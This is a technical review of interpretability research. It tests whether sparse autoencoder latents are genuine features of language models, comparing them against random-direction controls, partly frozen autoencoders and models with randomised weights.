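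However, the comparison favours contrastive directions in one respect. The push from English to Mandarin subtracts the average English activation and adds the average Mandarin one, and because the prompts were in English, it removed something that was present. Increasing a latent that is already active resembles Lindsey's doubling, and switching on a Mandarin latent adds something without removing the English. Lindsey's results suggest that removal has the larger effect, so this difference may explain some of the gap.

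The concepts were also unusually influential. A change of language affects nearly every possible next word, while a latent for legal citations matters only occasionally. A more informative test would compare contrastive directions and latents for the same less influential concept, such as the past tense, on prompts that don't already contain its opposite.

### Latents against their own blends

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim partly addressed this problem by using thirty generic prompts, each a five-token snippet of web text. At layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, contrastive directions for wealth and gender still produced a larger response than isotropic directions, which are a weak baseline. But at the least favourable angle, this was true for only 63% of the prompts, where chance would give about 50%. The very large gap in the March experiments may therefore depend partly on the choice of concepts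 and prompts.

Their main measure, the exponent p, is above 2 when a blend of two directions needs a larger rescaled push than either direction alone. It does not compare raw sensitivity.

They give a theoretical reason to focus on blends. If p is 2, the response to a direction d depends only on dᵀAd, where A is a fixed matrix. A has at most as many independent axes as the activation has dimensions, so it can't single out the much larger number of feature directions that superposition requires. Suppose two perpendicular axes of A each give a response of 10, and a weaker feature gives 1. An even blend of the two axes also gives 10, so the model is far more sensitive to this blend, which is not a feature, than to the weaker feature. Error correction can favour features over arbitrary blends only if p is above 2.

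Latents score higher than random directions on this measure. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the 33 most active latents in an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public set for Gemma models, and found an average exponent of 2.28 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47). At that exponent, an even blend of two equally sensitive latents would need a push about 4% larger than either latent alone for the same effect, compared with 6% for contrastive directions and less than 1% for random differences. Directions from MELBO, a method that searches for the push that changes later layers most, had an exponent of 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42).

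This is compatible with the March result, because the rescaling removes any difference in how far a direction must be pushed. Latents can need large pushes, as random directions do, and still need smaller ones than their blends do. The two results also involve different latents. The 33 most active ones are about 0.2% of the roughly 16,000 in that autoencoder, and such frequently active latents may be unusual. The latent result comes from Gemma alone, whereas the contrastive result holds in six models.

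An exponent of 2.28 could mean that latents only approximate the true features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. They also tested a small artificial network that removes noise from its input and whose features they knew. The true features had exponents between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features had exponents between 2.3 and 2.6. By this comparison, latents might be fairly close to the directions the model uses. But the artificial network has only two layers and on-or-off features, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim place little weight on its exact values.

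A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, some directions found by maximising the exponent did not otherwise behave like features.

### What a weak response can mean

If a latent's effect is no stronger than a random direction's, the autoencoder may have found the wrong direction or split one feature over several latents. The latent may also be a real feature that is irrelevant to the text at hand. These explanations predict different results, so one can partly tell them apart.

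A slightly wrong direction should weaken the response only slightly. A push of length 10 along a latent with cosine similarity 0.8 to the true feature raises the reading of that feature by 8, so a push 25% longer would compensate. A latent would need a push three times as long only if its similarity were about 0.33. The latents in the March study needed much larger angles than the contrastive directions did, so small misalignments could explain the rest of the gap only if the concepts and prompts explained most of it.

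A latent's decoder direction describes what an activation contains when the latent is active, but pushing along it may not be the best way to produce the latent's effect. *Improving Steering Vectors* (2024) used an autoencoder to measure how a push changes the latents, then built vectors that activate a chosen latent with few side effects. Overall, these vectors balanced the intended effect against coherent text better than the latent's decoder direction did.

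Another possibility is that the latents are all real features, but the autoencoder missed the ones that most affect the model's output. *Features that Make a Difference* argues that an autoencoder trained only on activations tends to neglect features with small activation values, even when they strongly influence the output.

Splitting a feature across several latents weakens a push along any one of them, much as misalignment does. If a feature's direction is an equal combination of k perpendicular latents, a push of length 10 along one of them raises the feature's reading by 10/√k. With four latents the reading rises by 5, so the push must be twice as long to have the full effect. A push of length 10 divided equally among all four would also have the full effect.

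*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how large a push each latent needs to produce a fixed effect on behaviour. The number of other decoder directions near a latent's own, and the similarity of the closest one, partly predicted the size of this push, with a rank correlation of up to about 0.55 in magnitude. In Qwen3-8B, these quantities predicted whether a latent could steer the model at all, but not how easily. A latent's sensitivity therefore seems to depend partly on how the autoencoder divides up activation space, not just on the model.

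A latent may have little effect simply because it is irrelevant to the text. For example, switching on a latent for legal citations in a recipe may change little because the later layers don't use it there. Irrelevance probably lowers the average effect in Lee and Heimersheim's experiment, since they drew inactive latents at random. It explains the March study's Mandarin latents less well. These latents were active on Mandarin text but had little effect on the English prompts, even though the contrastive direction had shown that the model was very responsive to a change of language on those same prompts. Misalignment, splitting and the failure to remove the English are better explanations there.

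*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that latents rarely have one consistent effect, which all of these explanations assume. Structured effects were more common among latents tied to factual attributes than among latents that seemed to point to other parts of the prompt, but even structured effects usually spread over several directions in the output. Averaging over many texts could therefore make a latent seem weak or vague even when it has a clear effect in each context.

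### Steering experiments with random controls

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations to change the text it writes. This is a more demanding test than the plateau experiments in one way, because the output has to change as intended. But most steering experiments compare methods with one another, and only some include random directions of equal length.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compared pushing a model against one latent, against three latents together, and along random directions, with a total length of about 18 in each case. Pushing against one latent damaged performance on unrelated control tasks at a rate of 12.5%, and pushing against three did so at a rate of 20.8%, while the random pushes did no damage. The variety of the text also collapsed under the latent pushes but not under the random ones.

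This shows that the model was much more sensitive to those latents than to isotropic directions, as GPT-2 small was. It is weak evidence that the latents are features, because there were only five controls, all isotropic, and because the latents' labels don't describe broken text. Pushing along any high-variance axis might break the text in the same way.

Contrastive directions have outperformed a broader set of controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144), compared with 0.001 for random directions of equal length. The gain was also close to zero for directions computed from example texts with shuffled labels, and for directions scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts.

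These averages make the controls look weaker than they are. A random direction is as likely to push the behaviour one way as the other, so the average over many directions will be near zero even if individual directions have large effects. A more informative measure is how often the contrastive direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of effects from random directions of equal length. It did so in 72.5% of cases, though with only 20 random directions per case, that percentile is a rough estimate.

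Comparisons between latents and other steering methods have had mixed results. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines steer better than sparse autoencoders, but latents have done well in later work. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), Xie found that steering with the single most relevant latent beat the mean activation difference on mathematical reasoning and matched it on an instruction-following test. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that latents controlled a model's choice of reasoning strategy 15% better on average than ordinary steering vectors.

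Both successes depended on choosing latents carefully. Xie observed that many of the highest-ranked latents captured things like punctuation instead of the intended concept, and had to let the push fade from token to token to stop the model from repeating single words. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* recommends picking latents by how much amplifying them shifts the model's next-token probabilities. This is sensible for steering, but latents selected for their strong effects can't show that latents in general have strong effects. The successes do show that some latents have strong effects, which an average over randomly chosen latents would hide.

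### A test based on the model's weights

All of these tests measure effects after a latent's layer. *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions* (Dabbah and Boag, 2024) instead examines the computation that produces a latent. Dabbah and Boag reasoned that a dedicated piece of computation should produce a real feature, so the feature's value should depend on the model's weights differently from the value of an arbitrary direction.

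They measured this with the *local learning coefficient*, which is roughly a count of how many weights matter. If a model's weights have the lowest possible loss, the nearby weights whose loss is less than ε higher form a region around them. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. For example, if a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight doesn't matter, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½.

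The *feature-targeted* version replaces the model's usual loss with one for a single direction. In the *functional* variant, the loss is how much the activation's reading along that direction changes when the weights change, counting only readings above a threshold. The *behavioural* variant puts the changed reading back into the original model and uses KL divergence to measure how much the output changes. A higher coefficient means more of the model's weights help determine the reading or its effect.

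Dabbah and Boag compared 500 latents at layer 9 of GPT-2 small with 500 random directions.

| Variant | Average for random directions | Average for latents | Errors when sorting by a single cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 21.9 | 60.7 | 0.4% |
| Behavioural | 47.8 | 52.7 | 8.5% |

The functional variant separates the two groups with an error of about 0.4%. A much simpler test did nearly as well, with an error of 1%. On the 16 examples where a direction's reading was strongest, this test replaces the reading with its average value and measures the resulting KL divergence.

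Heimersheim objected in a comment that random directions were probably a weak baseline, because activations vary far more along some axes than along others. He recommended using combinations of latents, or directions towards other activations, as baselines. The same weakness made reconstruction errors look pathological, and it could affect both tests. If latents lie along axes where activations vary a lot, changing the weights may disturb their readings more than for random directions, and removing those readings may damage the output more, whether or not the latents are features. Another commenter asked whether the average of several latents would score like a single latent, which would suggest that the whole region is special rather than the individual directions.

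It is unclear whether a feature should have the higher coefficient. Another commenter argued that a random direction picks up many features at once, so its reading depends on all the weights that produce any of them. A feature computed by one small circuit would then have a lower coefficient than a random direction. Dabbah and Boag replied that they had been unsure which result to expect. They suggested that all directions may share a background level of dependence on the weights, and that a feature also depends on the weights of its own circuit. They considered their results some evidence for this explanation, but not conclusive. Comparing latents with blends of latents would test it more directly, since blends lie in the same region of activation space as latents.

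## Training autoencoders with random directions held fixed

The experiments so far compare random directions with ones that an autoencoder has already learned. Another approach is to fix part of the autoencoder at random values, train the rest, and see how far its scores fall. If the restricted autoencoder scores as well as an ordinary one, a good score can't show that training found the model's features. Anton Korznikov and colleagues tried this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026, since revised).

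### Three partly random autoencoders

Training normally starts from random encoder weights and random decoder directions and adjusts both. Korznikov and colleagues restricted it in three ways.

A *frozen decoder* keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value. The encoder still learns which of these fixed directions to switch on for each activation, and how strongly.

In a *soft-frozen decoder*, each decoder direction can move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting value stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder is again trained without constraints.

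A *frozen encoder* keeps the encoder weights fixed at random values. Each latent then responds to a random projection of the activation, and training changes only the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

As in the perturbation experiments, the random values can be isotropic or covariance-matched, and the choice again affects the results. On one layer, a frozen decoder's explained variance was 0.43 with isotropic directions and 0.57 with covariance-matched ones. For their main comparisons, Korznikov and colleagues used the initialization that worked better for each restriction, which was covariance-matched for the frozen decoder and isotropic for the other two.

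They trained autoencoders at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens for each autoencoder. The Gemma autoencoders had 73,728 latents and the Llama ones had 131,072. Both have 32 latents per dimension of the residual stream, the same ratio as Joseph Bloom's autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Most of the comparisons used two designs. *BatchTopK* keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens, and *JumpReLU* sets a latent's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. The detailed results are for an L0 of 160, meaning an average of 160 active latents per token, compared with about 21 in the GPT-2 autoencoder that Giglemiani and colleagues used.

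### How the tests work

Korznikov and colleagues compared the autoencoders on four main scores. At Gemma's layer 12, the best partly random autoencoder scored 0.79 on explained variance, against 0.85 for the fully trained one. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. According to the abstract, the partly random baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders on the last three scores.

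For the interpretability score, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 latents at random from each autoencoder, leaving out those that almost never activate. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most, and a separate copy used the description to predict which of 100 new texts activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

*Sparse probing* tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French. The test ranks latents by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier on only the top k. With k = 1, this amounts to finding the best cutoff on a single latent. The concepts covered professions, product reviews and their sentiment, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Random guessing again scores 0.5.

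The causal editing test, *RAVEL*, is the only one of the four that measures how latents affect the model's answers. To change the country the model assigns to Paris, for example, the experimenter runs the autoencoder on the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", then trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The decoder turns the edited latents back into an activation, and the model continues the text. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The *cause* score is how often the intended attribute changes, the *isolation* score is how often the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is their average.

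An edit with no effect would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which average to 0.5. A RAVEL score near 0.5 can therefore mean that editing the latents had no effect.

### How close the match is

No single partly random autoencoder achieved all four of the headline scores. The following results are for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
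|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder, but the explained variance and editing scores come from a soft-frozen one, which does worse on probing and much better on editing. With fully random directions, the editing score drops from 0.72 to about 0.56, not far above the 0.5 for an edit that does nothing.

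The probing results look closer with one latent than with five. With five, the best partly random autoencoder trails by 0.05 and the soft-frozen one by 0.13. The five-latent test is also more precise, according to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran the same tests with five random seeds on a public autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma. From the spread of the scores, he calculated that two single runs must differ by 0.035 with one latent, or 0.012 with five, to show a reliable difference. A single run of the one-latent test would therefore probably miss the headline gap of 0.03, but both five-latent gaps are well above 0.012.

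Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests also count against the claim that partly random autoencoders generally match fully trained ones. They compared the fully trained autoencoder with five partly random versions, for both designs and on all three layers, giving 30 comparisons per score. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of one-latent probing and 20 of editing. The version with the soft-frozen decoder came closest. On Llama, for example, its probing and editing scores never differed significantly from the fully trained autoencoder's.

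On Llama and on Gemma's layer 19, though, similar editing scores are no evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones, because RAVEL scores there hardly differ between working and broken autoencoders. Every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One Llama autoencoder with a covariance-matched frozen decoder failed to train at all, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

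Layer 12 is therefore the only useful test of editing. The soft-frozen decoder leads the fully trained autoencoder there by 0.01, much less than the standard deviation of either score (about 0.04 to 0.05), so the two are tied. At a higher L0 of 320, the soft-frozen decoder reached 0.78, higher than any score the fully trained autoencoder achieved. These results support the claim that a soft-frozen decoder matches a fully trained autoencoder on editing.

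### What stays free to learn

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a latent is active and how strongly. The encoder determines both, and it still learns when the decoder is frozen, so a latent with a random decoder direction can learn to be active only on French text. A high score for such a latent is a useful warning that the test ignores decoder directions, but it doesn't show that random activation patterns are as interpretable as learned ones.

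The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for these two tests, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, whereas the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. On one-latent probing it scored 0.64, clearly below the fully trained autoencoder's 0.72 but still more than half as far above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary. Among 73,728 random projections, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probe uses the best of them. This seems right, so a probing score should always be reported with the score of a random encoder of the same size.

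Size also helps explain how a frozen decoder can account for about half of the variance without learning any directions. A rough calculation that is not in the paper shows how. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. The best of 73,728 random directions will typically have a similarity of about 0.09 to any given vector. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes 0.09², or about 0.8%, of its squared length. Doing this 160 times, each time with the best direction for what is left, would leave about

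0.992¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.28

of the squared length, so it would remove about 72%. A real encoder has to choose all its latents in one step and does worse, but an explained variance of 0.43 to 0.57 is not surprising for random directions.

### What a cosine similarity of 0.8 permits

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest part of the case, so it matters how random its directions really are. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. The arithmetic in this paragraph and the next is again not the paper's. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u the direction of a feature. The two are almost perpendicular, because r is random. The latent can then move to

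d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This vector has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity to r is 0.8, so it satisfies the restriction, and its similarity to the feature is 0.6.

Almost any latent can do this for almost any feature. The best of 73,728 fixed random directions has a similarity of only about 0.09 to a given feature. If that direction could move as far as a soft-frozen latent can, its similarity could reach 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.996, or about 0.67. The random part of d, 0.8r, is spread thinly over many features, so later layers may partly correct for it. A soft-frozen latent can therefore be a noisy version of a feature's direction, while a truly random direction almost never is.

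Korznikov and colleagues reach a different conclusion by asking how likely the allowed region around at least one starting direction is to contain a given feature. All the directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a starting direction form a cap on the surface of a sphere. In n dimensions, the chance that a random feature falls inside one such cap is at most exp(−0.8²n/2). Multiplying by the number of latents gives

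73,728 × exp(−0.8² × 2304/2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶

So a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of pointing exactly along an arbitrary feature. They infer that its good scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". The bound is correct, but the inference doesn't follow, because the bound only concerns exact alignment. A latent could still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature, which may be enough to do well on these tests.

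This inference is part of their *lazy training* hypothesis, that autoencoders get most of their performance by slightly adjusting their random starting values, without finding new directions. They observed that after 5% of its training, one JumpReLU autoencoder had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. After 10% of training, the directions' similarities to their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8.

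This shows that the directions need not move far early in training, but the results for autoencoders with the same isotropic start suggest that the movement still matters. With BatchTopK at layer 12, explained variance was 0.43 when the directions were frozen, 0.79 when they could move by up to 37 degrees, and 0.85 when they could move freely. The limited movement accounts for about five sixths of the gain in explained variance and all of the gain on editing, where the score rose from 0.56 to 0.73. If small, uninformative adjustments to random directions were enough, freezing the directions should have lowered the scores much less.

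The frozen decoder's low editing score doesn't seem to be due to poor reconstruction alone, because the frozen encoder's explained variance was about as low, at 0.48, but it scored 0.64 on editing. The frozen encoder has learned directions with random activation patterns, whereas only the activation patterns are learned in the frozen decoder. Learned directions therefore seem to matter more for changing what the model writes, at least on this layer. This is modest evidence that latents carry more information about the model's computation than random directions do, though many readers will take the paper as evidence against that.

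A learned direction still may not be a feature. If a latent limited to a similarity of about 0.67 does as well on editing as an unrestricted one, we can't tell from the editing score whether the unrestricted latents are any closer than that to the model's own variables.

### Recovering known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a direction, and each activation was a weighted sum of the directions of its active features. Features were active independently of one another. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it.

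They gave the features very unequal frequencies, as in real text, and tested four autoencoder designs: BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and TopK. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder must also reconstruct activations from the first part of its dictionary alone, which encourages it to put general concepts there. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every activation. The first three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining around 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43%, but like the others it found only the frequent features.

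The squared-error loss explains much of this. A feature that is active with strength 1 on a fraction p of tokens has a variance of p(1 − p). That is 0.16 for a feature active on 20% of tokens and about 0.002 for one active on 0.2%, so missing the rare feature adds about 80 times less to the loss. An autoencoder can fail to reconstruct thousands of rare features and still explain most of the variance.

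But rarity can't be the whole explanation. When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while Matryoshka recovered 0.03% and BatchTopK and JumpReLU did no better. Korznikov and colleagues were surprised by this and suggest that TopK's simpler rule may be more stable in an artificial setting. They doubt that its success carries over to language models, because partly random TopK autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on Gemma. But if the tests on Gemma don't measure whether an autoencoder has found the features, close scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

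The artificial data also lacked the relations between features that real text has. Korznikov and colleagues thought more realistic data would be unlikely to help, and their revised paper includes a test on a richer benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Its artificial activations are built from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and about two thirds of all features form trees in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when its more general parent, "dog", is active. Features with the same parent are never active together.

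For each true feature, Korznikov and colleagues found the latent with the most similar decoder direction and averaged these similarities. The results with about 100 active latents were:

| Design | Explained variance | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka's score of 0.38 is poor, because even unrelated directions would score about 0.15. A benchmark feature typically has that similarity to its closest neighbour among the other features.

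Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got a different ranking on the same benchmark, with Matryoshka autoencoders recovering the features best despite poor reconstructions. They used 4,096 latents, kept the L0 between 15 and 45, and matched each latent to a different feature before averaging, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own artificial test. The share of features a design recovers evidently depends a lot on such choices, so the 7 to 9% figure should not be taken as an estimate for language models.

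The two studies do agree that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee feature recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's clearest example is the *Matching Pursuit* autoencoder, which picks latents one at a time, choosing each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. It reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly. When they packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose and its recovery got worse, apparently because it was using chance overlaps between feature directions to improve reconstruction.

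Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measured how well each latent's activity predicts when its feature is present. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88, and linear classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97. Every feature in this benchmark is a direction by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain the shortfall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute it to the autoencoders and their training. Part of it comes from the deliberately small dictionary, which has one latent for every four features and so encourages latents to mix several features. They defend this choice by arguing that a real model probably has more features than any autoencoder has latents.

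### A critique of the scores

The February abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that autoencoders "fail at their core task" and "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised abstract, in the listing for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, is more careful. It specifies that three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the artificial features, and concludes that current scores are "insufficient to certify" that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. It still says that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders.

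The revised paper also proposes that researchers routinely check new designs by training all three partly random versions on the same data, with several random seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each score instead of a single pass or fail. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a contribution to better evaluation and "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". Their evidence supports this reading much better than the February one. It shows that explained variance can be high when most features are missing, and that interpretability and probing scores can be high when the decoder directions are random. It remains an open question whether the latents of a fully trained autoencoder are features.

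Chanin's audit of the same family of tests, which he describes as complementary, is the closest thing to a published reply. Using *SynthSAEBench*, he found that autoencoders that recover more of the known features generally also score higher on probing. When the concept was a single feature within the autoencoder's capacity, the rank correlation between one-latent probing and recovery was 0.70. Probing therefore measures something about an autoencoder's quality, even though the results with random parts might suggest otherwise.

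However, the probing score stops rising long before the autoencoders fully recover the true features. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained autoencoders had an accuracy above 0.99 on these single-feature concepts, while their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This may be one reason such different autoencoders get similar scores in Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons. Chanin couldn't check interpretability or RAVEL this way, because both require real text and a real language model.

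He found that a newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable test he examined. With one latent, it can detect a difference of about 0.004 between two single runs, roughly a ninth of the smallest difference the older version can detect. Repeating the comparison between frozen and fully trained autoencoders with this version would give a much better estimate of the gap, which is 0.03 in the headline figures.

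## Training autoencoders on models with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* freezes parts of the autoencoder, which shows how much a score depends on what the autoencoder learns. The opposite control trains the autoencoder as usual but randomises the language model's weights. This model still turns text into activations, but it has learned nothing, so an autoencoder can't score well on it by finding learned computation.

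### Five versions of each model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia, a family of language models from 2023. They used models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each. The versions differ in their layer weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

| Version | Layer weights | Token embeddings |
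|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Step 0 | The model's own values before training | The model's own values before training |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token appears |

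Matching the mean and variance keeps the random weights at about the same scale as the trained ones. This may explain why the re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the step 0 models did. In the noise control, a word such as "dog" enters the model as a different vector each time it appears, so the activations carry no information about the text and the latents should be impossible to describe.

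Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens of web text. Each autoencoder had 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream and kept the 32 largest at each token. They picked 100 latents at random from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. They then used *fuzzing*, a version of the interpretability score that marks certain tokens in a text. The latent is active on the marked tokens in some examples but not in others, and the Llama model has to tell the two kinds apart using only the description. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

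At every model size, the random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control. The paper also lists individual results for 16 randomly sampled latents in each version of the largest model, two from every fourth layer. Their averages give a rough idea of the differences. The last two columns show the *token entropy*, which measures how many different tokens a latent is active on.

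| Version | Fuzzing score | Token entropy, layers 0 to 8 | Token entropy, layers 12 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Fully re-randomised | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

With so few latents, the differences among the first four scores are too small to mean anything. But the gap between them and the noise control is large, and so is the gap in entropy between the trained and random models at later layers.

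Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models. Heap and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with more training data, a billion tokens, and found similar results. On the 1-billion-parameter model, they also tried very small autoencoders, with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These reconstructed activations much worse but had similar interpretability scores, so the score seems insensitive to the autoencoder's quality as well as to the model's training.

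Some other tests do distinguish trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* compares autoencoders trained on the normal 1-billion-parameter Pythia with autoencoders trained on a version with random weights. The trained model's latents were only slightly more interpretable, but they did much better on sparse probing and on a test of whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted clue, such as gender, from a classifier. The random model's latents did better on a test of whether deleting the latents for one class disrupts only the classifier for that class.

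The benchmark's developers warn that such comparisons can mislead, because they designed the tests to compare autoencoders trained on the same model. Even an ordinary linear classifier usually does worse on a random model's activations. The probing gap may therefore arise because those activations contain less usable information, regardless of the autoencoder. This would also explain why frozen decoders lose so little on one-latent probing, since they still work with a trained model's activations.

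### Measuring how abstract a latent is

Heap and colleagues suspected that the similar scores hid a difference in what the latents describe. To measure it, they took the texts that activate a latent most and worked out the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct token. The token entropy is then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

This measure is zero if the latent is active on only one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. The published values are all below 1, so they were probably divided by a maximum, and only comparisons between them are informative.

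Entropy rises with depth in the trained model but stays low at every layer in the random models. Early latents in the trained model tend to respond to particular tokens, and later ones to groups of different tokens. For example, a latent at layer 20 of the trained model is active on surnames such as Dunham, Jolie and Colman, with an entropy of 0.64 and a fuzzing score of 0.90. In the examples shown, the names all belong to actresses, which the automatic description misses. A latent at layer 24 of the fully re-randomised model is active only on the word "vegetables", with an entropy of zero and a fuzzing score of 0.96.

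High entropy alone doesn't mean a latent is abstract. The noise control has the highest entropy in the table because its latents are active on tokens with nothing in common. Entropy also misses some kinds of abstraction. A latent that is active on "bank" only when it means the side of a river would have an entropy of zero, even though the model must use context to tell that meaning from others.

In random models, latents with higher entropy generally had lower interpretability scores. This pattern was weaker in the trained model, which also had latents that were spread over many tokens yet easy to describe. These latents are the best candidates for something the model has learned, but averaging the interpretability scores hides them.

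Random models can even have higher average scores than trained ones. In the sample from the largest model, the trained model's latents at layers 20 to 28 have an average score of 0.75, while the three kinds of random model average between 0.86 and 0.93. A latent that responds to one word is easier to describe than one that responds to a loosely defined theme. A latent can also score highly without responding to a single concept. For example, one latent in the fully re-randomised model scored 0.92 and is described as responding to "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog".

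### How a random network produces readable latents

The simplest explanation is that the activations still encode each token's identity, because the layers only add to its embedding. A layer's random weights are fixed, so the same input always produces the same output. Attention adds information from other tokens, which varies from text to text, but the activations for "vegetables" should still share a large component wherever the word appears. An autoencoder can find this component and assign a latent to it.

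The autoencoder also has plenty of latents to do this. The largest Pythia model has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With 64 latents per dimension, its autoencoder has 262,144 latents, or about five per token. The low entropy in random models fits this explanation. So does the noise control, where tokens have no consistent embedding and scores fall to chance even though the layers are trained. However, the noise also removes all other information about the text, so this control doesn't isolate the effect of token identity.

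Heap and colleagues propose a broader explanation, that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of feature directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the strengths zᵢ equal to zero. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

Multiplying by W changes the directions but not the strengths, so the result is just as sparse. If z₁ is the strength of a topic in the text, an autoencoder trained on Wx could learn a latent for that topic, even though W is random.

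Real layers also contain a nonlinear step, so this argument isn't enough by itself. Heap and colleagues therefore built artificial inputs from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed them through a small untrained network with one hidden layer. For comparison, they used normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They trained autoencoders on the inputs and outputs, and measured how sparse the latents were at a given explained variance.

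The artificial inputs allowed much sparser latents than the noise did, as expected. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random network, because even the network's outputs for noise allowed fairly sparse latents. A random network may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve structure already in the input. Real word vectors also allowed sparser latents after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more in a transformer.

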